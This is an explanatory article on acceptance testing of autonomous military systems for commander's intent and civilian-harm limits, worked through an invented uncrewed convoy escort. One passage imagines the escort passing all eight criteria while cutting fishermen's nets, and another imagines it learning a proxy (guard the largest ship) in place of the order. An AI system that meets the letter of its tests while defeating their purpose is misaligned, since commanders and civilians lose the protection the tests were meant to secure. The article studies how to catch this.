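# Acceptance tests for autonomous military systems: measuring whether they follow commander's intent and stay within civilian-harm limits

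## What an acceptance test has to show, and what current policy demands

An acceptance test determines whether a buyer or commander takes a system into use. Armed forces run such tests on ships, radios and missiles, and the procedure varies little. Before any trial, the buyer and maker write down what the system must do and how often it may fail. They also specify the test article, which is the exact thing under test. For an autonomous system, this includes the software version, sensors, weapon and operators' instructions as well as the hull or airframe. Testers run the trials and record a result. Someone with the authority to decide then accepts the system, accepts it with restrictions, sends it back, or orders more trials.

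The criteria have to be set before the trial, because people who choose them after seeing the results can nearly always interpret them so that the system passes. A wrongful engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the system had no permission to attack. Suppose the system commits two in a trial, both against boats. If nobody specified beforehand which boats it was not allowed to attack, the programme office can decide that one of the two had behaved like an attacker, which halves the failure count without making the system any safer.

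An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It should do what its commander meant and keep civilian harm within set limits, but these two requirements are especially hard to write down in advance.

In the escort example, an invented case, an uncrewed vessel guards a convoy and may disable attacking boats inside a marked area. Of every 1,000 boats it meets, 20 are hostile and 980 are civilian. The buyer's limit is 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian boats met. A vessel that treated every boat as civilian would classify 98% of them correctly and never break the limit, but it would let all 20 attackers through. A vessel that fired on one in 100 civilian boats would classify 99% of civilian boats correctly, but its rate of wrongful engagements would be ten times the limit. Because a single accuracy figure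 would hide both failures, the buyer needs at least one criterion for protecting the convoy and a separate one for sparing civilians.

Military testers do both developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements. For the invented escort, these might include staying inside the marked area when someone jams its satellite navigation, or telling a skiff from a buoy on camera at the specified range. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its users in realistic conditions. Sailors from the unit that will own the escort run it among real fishing traffic while a team playing the attackers tries to fool it. A vessel can meet its whole specification and still fail at sea if whoever wrote the specification did not anticipate attackers who pose as fishermen by hanging nets over the side and moving at trawling speed.

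Neither kind of testing measures trust, which is the reliance people actually place in a system. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. A crew may trust a bad system because three quiet patrols went well, or switch off a good one after a single odd manoeuvre. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a remark by Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, that people must be confident that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". An acceptance test can supply or remove grounds for that confidence, but a survey of how confident the operators feel cannot.

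### Commander's intent

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state, written so that subordinates can act well when the plan no longer fits. US joint doctrine bases its definition on the purpose and end state, and the Army's manual on mission command, ADP 6-0 (2019), repeats it; Army planners add the key tasks. In British doctrine, the commander also says what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to decide much of how to do it.

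For the invented escort, the order might run to two sentences:

> Bring the convoy through the strait with every ship fit to unload on arrival. Stop boats that attack it inside the marked area, and give the fishing fleet no reason to side with the attackers.

A competent lieutenant could act on that. But suppose a boat opens fire from just outside the marked area. The rules of engagement (the orders that set when, where and against whom a unit may use force) forbid the escort to shoot back, but they don't specify whether it should move between the boat and the convoy, signal the convoy to turn away, or hold its station in case the boat is a decoy. Or suppose an attacker breaks off and runs in among the fishing boats, still inside the area. Disabling it there would comply with the wording about stopping attackers, but might well turn the fishing fleet against the convoy.

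The commander could have covered both cases but left them out on purpose, because no order can list every such case and a detailed instruction can be worse than none once the situation has changed. The commander relies instead on training and experience that the subordinates share. An uncrewed vessel has no such background and acts on whatever its designers programmed or trained into it. The acceptance test is the buyer's chance to find out what that was. Someone must therefore break the order down into criteria that the vessel can pass or fail in a trial, which restores some of the detail the commander omitted.

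### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in November 2012 to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's list of causes of failure included human error, breakdowns between operator and machine, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. That list is a reason to define the test article broadly, since failures outside the targeting software can also lead to a wrongful engagement.

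The version of 25 January 2023 replaced the 2012 directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) said it "revises, but does not radically change" the earlier policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Some small changes in wording matter a good deal to testers, though. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, annotated the new text clause by clause. He had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his notes are well informed but perhaps friendly to the policy.

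The directive covers armed systems that apply lethal or non-lethal force, but not unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities or manually steered munitions. The invented escort would fall under it even if it only fouled propellers. Every system it covers must go through rigorous verification and validation (checks that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits the job) and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training, doctrine and tactics, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" about how the system will behave.

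Part of that behaviour is to "function as anticipated" in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Nobody can check this unless somebody has recorded what they anticipated, which is another reason to fix the criteria first. A fixed list of scenarios also doesn't test the system against an adversary who adapts. In the escort example, attackers who lost several boats in the first week would come back in the second with different boats, or behind a civilian one. A test that covered only the first week's tactics would provide little evidence of how the system would perform in the second.

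The directive also requires systems to complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". According to Scharre, the 2012 text set only the time limit. He takes the added geographic limit to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unless they are limited in both time and space.

The clause about intentions can be read in two ways, which require different tests. On a narrow reading, the commander's intentions set the limits, and the tester checks the vessel's log against a clock and a chart. On a wider reading, the engagement as a whole has to be one the commander would have wanted. The invented escort that disables an attacker in the middle of the fishing fleet passes on the narrow reading, since it fired inside the area and at a hostile boat, but it may well fail on the wider one.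 The grammar slightly favours the narrow reading, but the wider one is closer to what a commander would care about. A tester who adopts the narrow reading should say so in the test plan, because readers of a pass certificate will tend to assume the wider one. The phrase "commander and operator" also complicates the test, since the two may want different things.

The next sentence is easier to test. It says that a system that cannot stay within its constraints must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before it continues. Testers can let the target boat cross the boundary halfway through an engagement, or cut the radio link, and see whether the escort stops.

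Scharre also points out that the 2023 text replaces "ensure" with "sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. He is right as a matter of policy, but the new wording also lets the person who writes the test make a more honest claim. Read literally, "ensure" allows no exceptions, and no finite number of trials can establish that a system will never fail. A tester held to "ensure" would have to either refuse to sign or certify something the trials have not shown.

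A test can show "sufficient confidence" if someone specifies how low the failure rate must be, how confident the tester must be that it is that low, and who decides that this is enough. In the escort example, the invented limit of 1 in 1,000 sets the failure rate, and the required confidence could be 95%. The general policy clause specifies none of the three, so a programme in a hurry could declare almost any evidence sufficient without contradicting it. The critics' worry about the softer wording is well founded here, and putting a number in the test plan would address it.

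The directive does assign people to produce such numbers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, as well as research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects these thresholds to help answer how safe a weapon must be before approval. The Under Secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon, and works with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for the department's AI ethical principles. The directive does not mention the commander's intentions in either duty. One of the principles helps the tester by requiring that AI capabilities have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. This amounts to requiring an operating envelope, which is the set of declared missions, places,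 times, conditions and opponents for which the buyer accepts the system.

In addition to testing, an autonomous weapon system needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A system that an operator supervises can skip these reviews, but not testing, if it attacks only materiel targets (equipment, not people) and defends either crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks or deployed uncrewed vessels. Scharre counts vehicles and aircraft as materiel, so boats presumably qualify. The invented escort might therefore avoid the senior reviews, but only if an operator supervises it.

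### The position in December 2026

The 2023 text may be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the update as pending in late July, and no press report of a new text had turned up by early December. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the 2023 text still stands, because the Pentagon can issue policy without announcing it. Anyone writing a real test should first check the department's directives site and work from the 2023 wording unless a newer text is there.

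The memorandum gives some hints about a successor. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the invented escort, a tester would measure reliability inside the operating envelope and robustness outside it, for example in the fog that the envelope excludes. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is closest to commander's intent, although a vessel could be fully steerable towards badly stated objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and correct it. None of the definitions includes a threshold. The memorandum also ordered standardised test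 and evaluation methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Two White House-level officials are to review the methods before any publication, and some may stay classified.

Experts disagree about how much the new policy will change. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change"; in the same article, the retired general Jack Shanahan called the deadline tight. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops, and how the new text would prevent friendly fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon should include both the drone that strikes and the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. If that definition were adopted, an acceptance test would have to cover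 the escort vessel together with any separate program ashore that identifies hostile boats for it.

No international standard supplements the American one. A UN conference in Geneva in November set no binding rules and allowed two more years for proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The Pentagon has already revised another document, its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out the official procedure US forces use to decide what to strike. It approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it and described it in June, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the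 speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The revision also includes new material on reducing civilian harm, warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is compatible with the chapter's account, if only because the official was describing the present and the chapter looks ahead. Moving people from initiating engagements to monitoring them greatly changes what a tester has to check. When a person starts each engagement, the tester can check whether the machine gave that person good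 information. When the machine starts it, the tester also has to find out whether the person monitoring it would notice a mistake and could stop it in the seconds available.

The offices that should turn principles into requirements are short of people. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported in October on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The figures on the central office are stronger evidence. It had filled three of its 10 authorised responsible-AI posts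 by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The directive requires weapons to be consistent with that plan, and it gives the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose organisation contains the office, a role in writing the testable requirements. Demand for tests will probably still rise, because a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operational capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

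### Three gaps

These documents give a tester a vague requirement. "Consistent with commander and operator intentions" has at least two readings, "sufficient confidence" has no number attached, and the order is incomplete by design. Someone below the level of the directive has to fill these gaps, and in doing so makes decisions about force and civilian risk that look like choices of wording. If the invented buyer had written "per 1,000 boats met" instead of "per 1,000 civilian boats met", the limit would have loosened slightly in this strait and a great deal in one where most of the boats were hostile.

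Even a precise requirement needs a test oracle, which is whatever is used to judge whether an observed action was right, such as a rule, a known answer, a panel of experts or an automated grader. Often there is no agreed right answer. Suppose a boat carrying armed men approaches the convoy in waters where fishermen carry rifles to defend themselves against pirates. One experienced officer would disable the boat and another would wait. The testers in a staged trial know who was aboard, but that doesn't settle what the escort should have done with the information it had. If the judges disagree about just one civilian boat in 100, there will be ten times as many disputed cases as failures allowed under the invented limit, and whether the vessel passes will depend on who is on the panel.

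The failures that matter most are too rare to observe in a trial of ordinary size. For example, a hypothetical escort vessel that wrongly attacks 1 in every 100 civilian boats is ten times worse than the limit. If a trial sends it past 100 civilian boats and the encounters are independent, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it attacks none of them, even though the buyer ought to reject it.

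## How to turn commander's intent into pass-or-fail statements

To turn an order into an acceptance test, the tester first divides it into its purpose, key tasks, end state, prohibitions, priorities when these conflict, and conditions under which the system should ask for guidance or stop. For each part, the tester then specifies what to observe, how to measure it, the threshold for passing, and when the criterion applies. This is fairly routine unless the commander left a part blank.

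Doctrine doesn't require commanders to state all six parts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Australian definition of intent, which covers purpose, method and end state. Under mission command, where subordinates are given the aim and left to find the means, leaders also set a risk threshold. The Australian definition doesn't cover what a subordinate should do when two parts of the order conflict. A trained officer can usually work it out, but a tester needs a written answer to score a vessel against.

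### Sorting the order

The purpose of the invented escort's order is to get the cargo ashore without making enemies of the fishermen. The key task is to stop boats that attack the convoy inside the marked area. In the end state, every ship has passed through the strait and can unload. Most of the prohibitions come from the rules of engagement: no firing at a boat outside the area, no attacking a civilian boat, and no firing after a recall. The order contains no priorities and no conditions for asking or stopping.

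The tester shouldn't fill in those blanks alone, because weighing the fishermen's safety against the convoy's is the commander's job. Presenting the commander with a short, concrete case is more likely to get a usable answer than asking whose safety matters more, since almost any commander will reply that both matter.

In one case, the attacker breaks off and runs in among the fishing boats. Read literally, the order requires the escort to fire, but the attacker is already leaving. The invented commander decides that the escort should hold fire and stay between the attacker and the convoy. The tester then changes the case so that the attacker turns back towards a freighter while a fishing boat is still 50 metres from the attacker. The commander wants to decide personally whether to fire, so the escort has to ask. If nobody answers, the escort must hold fire, warn the freighter and use its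 own hull as an obstacle.

The tester also needs a case in which the escort should withdraw. Someone jams its satellite navigation while a hostile boat runs along the edge of the marked area, and the escort can no longer tell whether the boat is inside it. The commander wants the escort to make its weapon safe and move closer to the convoy until it has a reliable position again. That may make the attack easier, and the commander should accept this risk before the trial.

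Prohibitions are easy to forget, so a checklist helps. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 possible sources of risk, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Each is phrased as a question, and the questions are sorted into 13 groups. A programme can rewrite any of them as a "shall" statement in a contract, which the three analysts expect will turn ethical principles into measurable obligations. However, a "shall" statement can be binding without being measurable. For example, "The vessel shall recognise protected persons" sets no numerical threshold, so a contractor and a buyer could disagree about whether the vessel meets it.

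### Writing the criteria

A requirement can also be vague even when it includes a number. Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, gives the example of a robotic ground vehicle that must hold its assigned formation position for 95% of manoeuvre operations. Nobody could test this without knowing what counts as being in position. Middleton's rewrite requires the vehicle to be 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of or behind it. The vehicle must start moving within 10 seconds of its neighbour, and if it is out of position, it must report this and say why.

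A second example in the same guide shows how to write a priority. It replaces "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats with a ranked list and two rules for overriding it. A threat already within range of friendly forces comes before any that is not, regardless of rank, and a directive from friendly forces overrides the earlier order. A tester can stage a case for each rule and check which threat the vehicle jams.

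The tester also has to define "stop" for the escort. It could mean that the attacking boat's engine is dead, that the boat has turned back, or that it has sunk. The commander's purpose is met if the boat can no longer hit a ship, so the tester tracks the boat and checks whether it halts or turns back before it comes within about 500 metres of a ship. The buyer expects the attackers' rockets to be accurate up to that range. The threshold of 18 attackers in 20 is a judgement about how much protection the convoy needs this one escort to provide.

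The full set might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Criterion and part of the order | What testers observe | Measure | Threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (purpose, end state) | Damage to each ship after a transit | Share of transits in which every ship can still unload | At least 19 in 20 | Any transit inside the operating envelope |
| Attackers (key task) | Track of each attacking boat | Share that halt or turn back before coming within 500 m of a ship | At least 18 in 20 | Attacker inside the marked area and more than 100 m from any fishing boat |
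| Civilians (prohibition) | Each use of force and the target's true identity | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 civilian boats met | At most 1 | Every encounter |
| Area (prohibition) | Target's true position at each shot | Shots at targets outside the area | None | Always |
| Recall (stopping) | When the recall arrives and when the weapon fires | Shots more than 5 seconds after the recall | None | Until the commander lifts the recall |
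| Fishing fleet (priority) | Shots and the escort's position | Share of cases in which it holds fire and stays between attacker and convoy | At least 19 in 20 | Attacker within 100 m of a fishing boat and moving away from the convoy |
| Asking (condition for asking) | Requests to the operator | Share of cases in which it asks before firing | At least 19 in 20 | Attacker within 100 m of a fishing boat and moving towards a ship |
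| Lost position (stopping) | Weapon status and course | Share of cases in which it makes the weapon safe within 5 seconds and closes on the convoy | At least 19 in 20 | Position error large enough to put the target outside the area |

The criteria have to work as a set, because a vessel could meet some of them in a useless way. For example, a vessel that asked the operator about every boat would pass the criterion on asking. But if a real sailor had to answer those requests, the queue would grow and attackers would get through while the vessel waited, so it would fail the criterion on attackers. The trial must therefore include a realistic operator, because an umpire who answered every request instantly would hide this failure.

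The tester should choose the conditions in the last column as carefully as the thresholds. A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks points out that an autonomous agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. Few human pilots would think the shape mattered. If the escort's marked area bends where the channel turns, the tester should include bent areas in the conditions, even though a sailor might think this too obvious to mention.

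A pass-or-fail result also reveals little about what went wrong. Middleton criticises "percent of mission time in position" as a measure because it doesn't show how far out the vehicle was, or why. The guide recommends recording the vehicle's actual spacing over time alongside the spacing it perceived. Suppose the escort fails a test by firing at a boat 40 metres outside the area. If it logged the boat as 10 metres inside, its navigation or sensors need fixing. If it logged the boat as outside, it ignored its boundary rule, which is more alarming.

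### Orders that software can check

A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California has worked since the 1990s on ways for people to keep control of uncrewed vehicles. It now writes orders that a commander can read and approve and that software can check for errors. The aim, according to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, is to give commanders confidence that distant systems will do what they are told and nothing they are told not to do. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study which Raytheon funded, describes the method.

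Planners first divide a mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, such as a possible breach of an ethical constraint, and the planners specify what the vehicle does next in each case. They write the phases in a structured command language that software can translate into commands for different robots. They then convert the mission order into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and the relations between them. Reasoning software searches the ontology for contradictions, and planners query it to check for missing prerequisites or unmet rules of engagement. Finally, they run the mission in simulation.

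Such an order can state rules of engagement as success or failure criteria for a phase, a time limit on delegated authority, or a constraint. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues give no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples of constraints in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*. The escort's marked area would be a constraint, and its duty to ask would be a required permission.

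The group limited each phase to three outcomes because of its experience with its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix. Phoenix ran a program modelled on a submarine commander's reasoning, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't, in general, prove such programs correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states and worked through every possible outcome. They have since simulated an eight-phase mission to recover a sailor overboard. If no phase repeats, the mission has at most 6,561 sequences of outcomes (3^8), which a computer can check in moments. If phases repeat, this limit no longer applies, so the group requires conditions that end a loop, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts, low power or a human override. As of 2020, the group had yet to express all of these conditions precisely in the command language.

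The group tests its method on four standard missions: recovering the sailor, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirate boats, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be transmitting like a warship. The pirate mission is close to the escort example. The vehicles search, approach, warn and, if necessary, attack, but a person has to confirm the identification and order any lethal force. The designers added a shortage of ammunition and left open whether the vehicles should then fight to the finish or wait in reserve. A commander has to fill in that choice in the order.

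In the hospital ship mission, following a rule literally defeats its purpose. An adversary places a transmitter on the ship to imitate a warship's signals. If the robots attack as soon as they sense a threat, they hit the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the other version, the robots must compare several sources to identify the contact and get a person's permission before using lethal force, so they report the signals and search for whoever is responsible. This is a good test case, but the comparison favors the second design by assuming that its added identification step and human check both work. A tester would need to find out how often the same signals fool the person approving the attack.

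The method is best at catching bad orders before launch. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, acknowledge that checking an order's syntax is not enough, and they use the ontology to address this. But an order can be free of contradictions and still not be what the commander wanted, and a vehicle with a perfect order can still mistake a fisherman for a pirate. The 2020 study lists demonstrations of the full method on all four missions, and a process for qualifying vehicles, as future work. For the escort, the structured order would be most useful after the trial, when testers could compare it with the vessel's log phase by phase.

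### One rule as a formula

Some criteria can be made exact enough for a program to decide pass or fail from the log. Temporal logic is a notation for claims that something holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) uses a version for drones in which the basic statements are inequalities about the vehicle's state and the rest of the grammar combines them. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points to a public catalogue of templates for common robot missions, which writers can use as a starting point.

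Take the rule "never engage outside the area, and stop within 5 seconds of a recall". Let d be the target's distance from the boundary in metres, positive inside the area and negative outside. Write G(a,b) for "at every moment from a to b seconds from now" and F(a,b) for "at some moment from a to b seconds from now". T is the length of the mission, and the weapon counts as silent once the mission ends. The arrow means "if this, then that". A first attempt might be:

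> G(0,T) (firing → d ≥ 0) and G(0,T) (recall → F(0,5) not firing)

The first half is fine. The second half has a serious mistake in it, because a gun that pauses for an instant between shots is "not firing" at some moment in those 5 seconds. It could go on shooting for another minute and pass. The corrected version is:

> G(0,T) (firing → d ≥ 0) and G(0,T) (recall → G(5,T) not firing)

In words, during the mission the weapon fires only at targets inside the area, and it doesn't fire from 5 seconds after a recall arrives until the mission ends. This is still stricter than the rule in the table, since it forbids firing even after the commander lifts the recall. The "until" operator can fix that, but its usual form requires the awaited event to happen, so the writer also has to allow for a recall that nobody lifts. Reading a formula back in words to the person who gave the order is an easy way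 to find such errors.

Even the corrected formula misses much of the commander's intent. "Firing" is clear enough for a gun, but the escort might lay a floating line to foul propellers, and the line could drift out of the area and catch a boat ten minutes later. The value of d depends on who measures it. If the tester takes it from the vessel's own log, and the vessel's navigation was being jammed when it fired, the formula may come out true for a shot at a boat that was outside the area. "Recall" could mean the moment the operator sends the order or the moment the vessel receives it, and an enemy may be able to lengthen the delay between the two.

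The formula also omits the mission's purpose. A vessel that never leaves harbour satisfies it, and so does one that disables an attacker in the middle of the fishing fleet, as long as it does so inside the area and before any recall. Matters of degree are also hard to express. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* notes that the logic used in work on planning surveillance routes doesn't itself express which route is best. "Disturb the fishing fleet as little as possible" would have the same problem unless someone replaced it with a fixed limit.

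Some systems also use these formulas to plan their own movements. The drone system in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* turns an instruction in everyday language into a formula, and it may relax some of the task goals when no route satisfies all of them. That is sensible for a drone that can't visit every point in time. The escort's planner, however, must never relax the ban on firing outside the area. The tester would have to establish which other clauses it may relax and stage situations in which it can't satisfy them all.

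Formal rules therefore suit the firm limits in the table, such as the area and recall criteria, much better than they suit the purpose. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends the method for the limits around a mission, because a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than any property one could prove.

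### Initiative or misreading

A machine will sometimes do something nobody expected because it made good use of the discretion its order left, and sometimes because it misinterpreted the order.

The test pilot in War on the Rocks met this problem while flying with the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to work alongside crewed fighters. On the first live flight with the programme's common autonomy software, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area and choose which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, so the pilot took over and sent it to a preplanned heading. But the pilot warns against treating every surprise as a fault, because machine behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". For example, on a patrol where one corner of the area has closed, an agent might cover more ground by cutting across instead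 of following the boundary. The pilot says operators have no guidance for judging whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

This is an anecdote from one flight, and the article gives no count of good and bad surprises. Taking control was clearly right at the time, since a wrong turn could have caused a collision. An acceptance tester has more time than a pilot in the air and should use it to find out whether the machine's surprises tend to be good or bad.

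Richard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a scenario in which a command system reorders priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. The system may have responded to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The new priorities are the same in both cases, and so are the new tasks given to units further down, so a commander can't tell from the output which happened.

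The same problem can arise on a smaller scale with the escort. During a trial, two fast boats approach a tanker from behind, and the escort leaves its station at the head of the convoy without orders and drops back beside the tanker. Its track on a chart would be the same under two explanations. It could be showing good initiative, because the tanker is the ship in danger. But the tanker is also the largest ship, and the escort may have learned in training to stay near the largest ship whenever fast boats appear.

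A pair of scenarios can distinguish an escort that understood its order from one that has learned to guard the largest ship. The tester reruns the scene with the same ships, weather, software, starting positions and two boats, but this time the boats head for a small freighter instead of the tanker. The former escort should go to the freighter, and the latter should go to the tanker again. The tester records both predictions before running either scenario.

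Many systems vary from run to run, so testers need to run each version more than once. Suppose the escort goes to the tanker in 19 of 20 runs of the first version. That result fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. If the escort then goes to the freighter in 18 of 20 runs of the second version, the largest-ship explanation is probably wrong. If it goes to the tanker in 17 of 20, what looked like initiative was a misreading. If it splits about evenly, nobody should rely on the vessel in this situation, whatever the cause. Twenty runs of each version are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they are enough to tell such different patterns apart.

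The tester should also vary details that are irrelevant to the order. For example, painting the freighter the same colour as the tanker shouldn't change where the escort goes. If it does, the escort is relying on colour, and an attacker could exploit that by repainting a ship.

A pair can only rule out a misreading that somebody thought of. An escort that follows the fastest boat would go to the right ship in both versions. Exposing that error takes another pair, in which the fastest boat is a police launch. It is also hard to change only one fact. Adding fishing boats adds radar clutter, and the escort may react to the clutter. Replacing the boats with buoys that give a similar radar echo would help show whether the escort is reacting to the boats or the clutter. Live runs at sea never match perfectly, so most pairs will have to run in simulation, with a few repeated on the water to check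 that the escort behaves the same way there.

If a system remembers earlier runs, the second run of a pair may turn out differently only because the first came before it. The tester can prevent this by restoring the same starting memory before each run. Richard and colleagues also describe the reverse experiment, in which testers change the memory and keep everything else fixed. They discuss replaying recorded runs and tracing which inputs and memories a system used. Tracing narrows the search, but it shows what was involved in a decision without establishing what caused it. A pair gives better evidence about causes because the tester controls the difference between the two runs. The evidence is still indirect, as Richard and colleagues say of paired comparisons in general, because it shows how behaviour shifts and not what the system "understood".

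The best candidates for pairs are decisions that look alike in a test plan but have very different consequences. There is no point in building a pair for every possible event. In another scenario from the same work, a system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also proposes removing the unit that protects the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who filed both under "reassignments" and sampled one could easily miss the dangerous one. For the escort, a useful pair would test the same change of station in open water, where it may not matter, and at the narrowest part of the strait, where it could lead to the loss of a ship. The commander also has to say beforehand what the right action is in each half, and if experienced officers disagree about it, the case is a poor choice for a pair.

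### Passing every criterion and missing the intent

Suppose the invented escort passes all eight criteria. The ships arrive fit to unload, and the escort stops 19 attackers in 20 and never fires at a fisherman. To reach the attackers quickly, it drives through the fishing grounds at full speed and cuts dozens of nets. Nothing in the table forbids this, because cutting a net without using force against the boat isn't a wrongful engagement. But the commander wanted to give the fishing fleet no reason to side with the attackers, and cutting its nets gives it a strong reason to do so.

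The mistake was in the table, where "give the fishing fleet no reason" became rules about shooting because that was the harm its writers had in mind. The spacing limits for Middleton's ground vehicle leave a similar gap. The vehicle could stay within all of them and still be in a poor place to jam the enemy, so the guide adds a separate measure that compares its position with the best one for jamming.

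A tester can look for such gaps without knowing in advance what they are. An officer who has read the order, but not the table, can watch a replay of the whole transit and say whether the commander would be content. The officer needs to see all of it because the ships' final positions wouldn't show the nets. The tester can also put people with fishing experience in the civilian boats and ask them afterwards whom they would warn next time, the convoy or the attackers. Unusually good results should be checked as well. If the escort reaches attackers much faster than its designers predicted, someone should find out what route it took.

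Once the tester has found the nets, they should report them alongside the eight passes and take the case back to the commander. Adding a criterion and marking the same trial against it would be choosing the rules after seeing the result, and leaving the nets out of the report would be just as wrong. The commander might decide that the escort may cross nets only when an attacker is within 1,000 metres of a ship. That becomes a ninth criterion, and the escort has to run the trials again, because a vessel that goes around the nets will take longer to reach the attackers and may no longer stop 18 in 20.

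## How to turn civilian-harm limits into measurable requirements

The table for the invented escort sets only one limit on harm to civilians, at most 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian boats met, but the law of war requires more. The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 (Department of War, 2026) lists three duties that its forces follow as policy. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that planners and crews take to reduce the harm. A tester can check much of distinction and precautions directly, but there is no agreed scale for measuring proportionality.

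### What a test can check

No-strike lists and closed areas are the easiest part of distinction to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) require US commands to list places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, dams and refugee camps, and to check each target against the latest list before an attack. For the escort, a tester could list a hospital ship and a ferry pier, stage attacks near both, and fail the vessel if it fires at either even once.

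The tester should also check how the escort handles changes to the list of protected places. The Joint Chiefs warn that late updates raise the risk of unintended damage, so the tester can add a pier to the list halfway through a run and time how long the escort takes to treat it as protected. A listed place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for fighting. Normally only the senior commander for the region, or a delegate, may remove it from the list, but troops under fire from it can usually shoot back without waiting. Before anyone simulates fire from the ferry pier, the escort's commander has to decide whether an uncrewed vessel gets the same exception.

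A list doesn't protect places that are missing from it. According to the Bloomberg article that NDTV republished, several targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to review. A tester could test such a check by leaving the pier off the military list but keeping it on the public chart.

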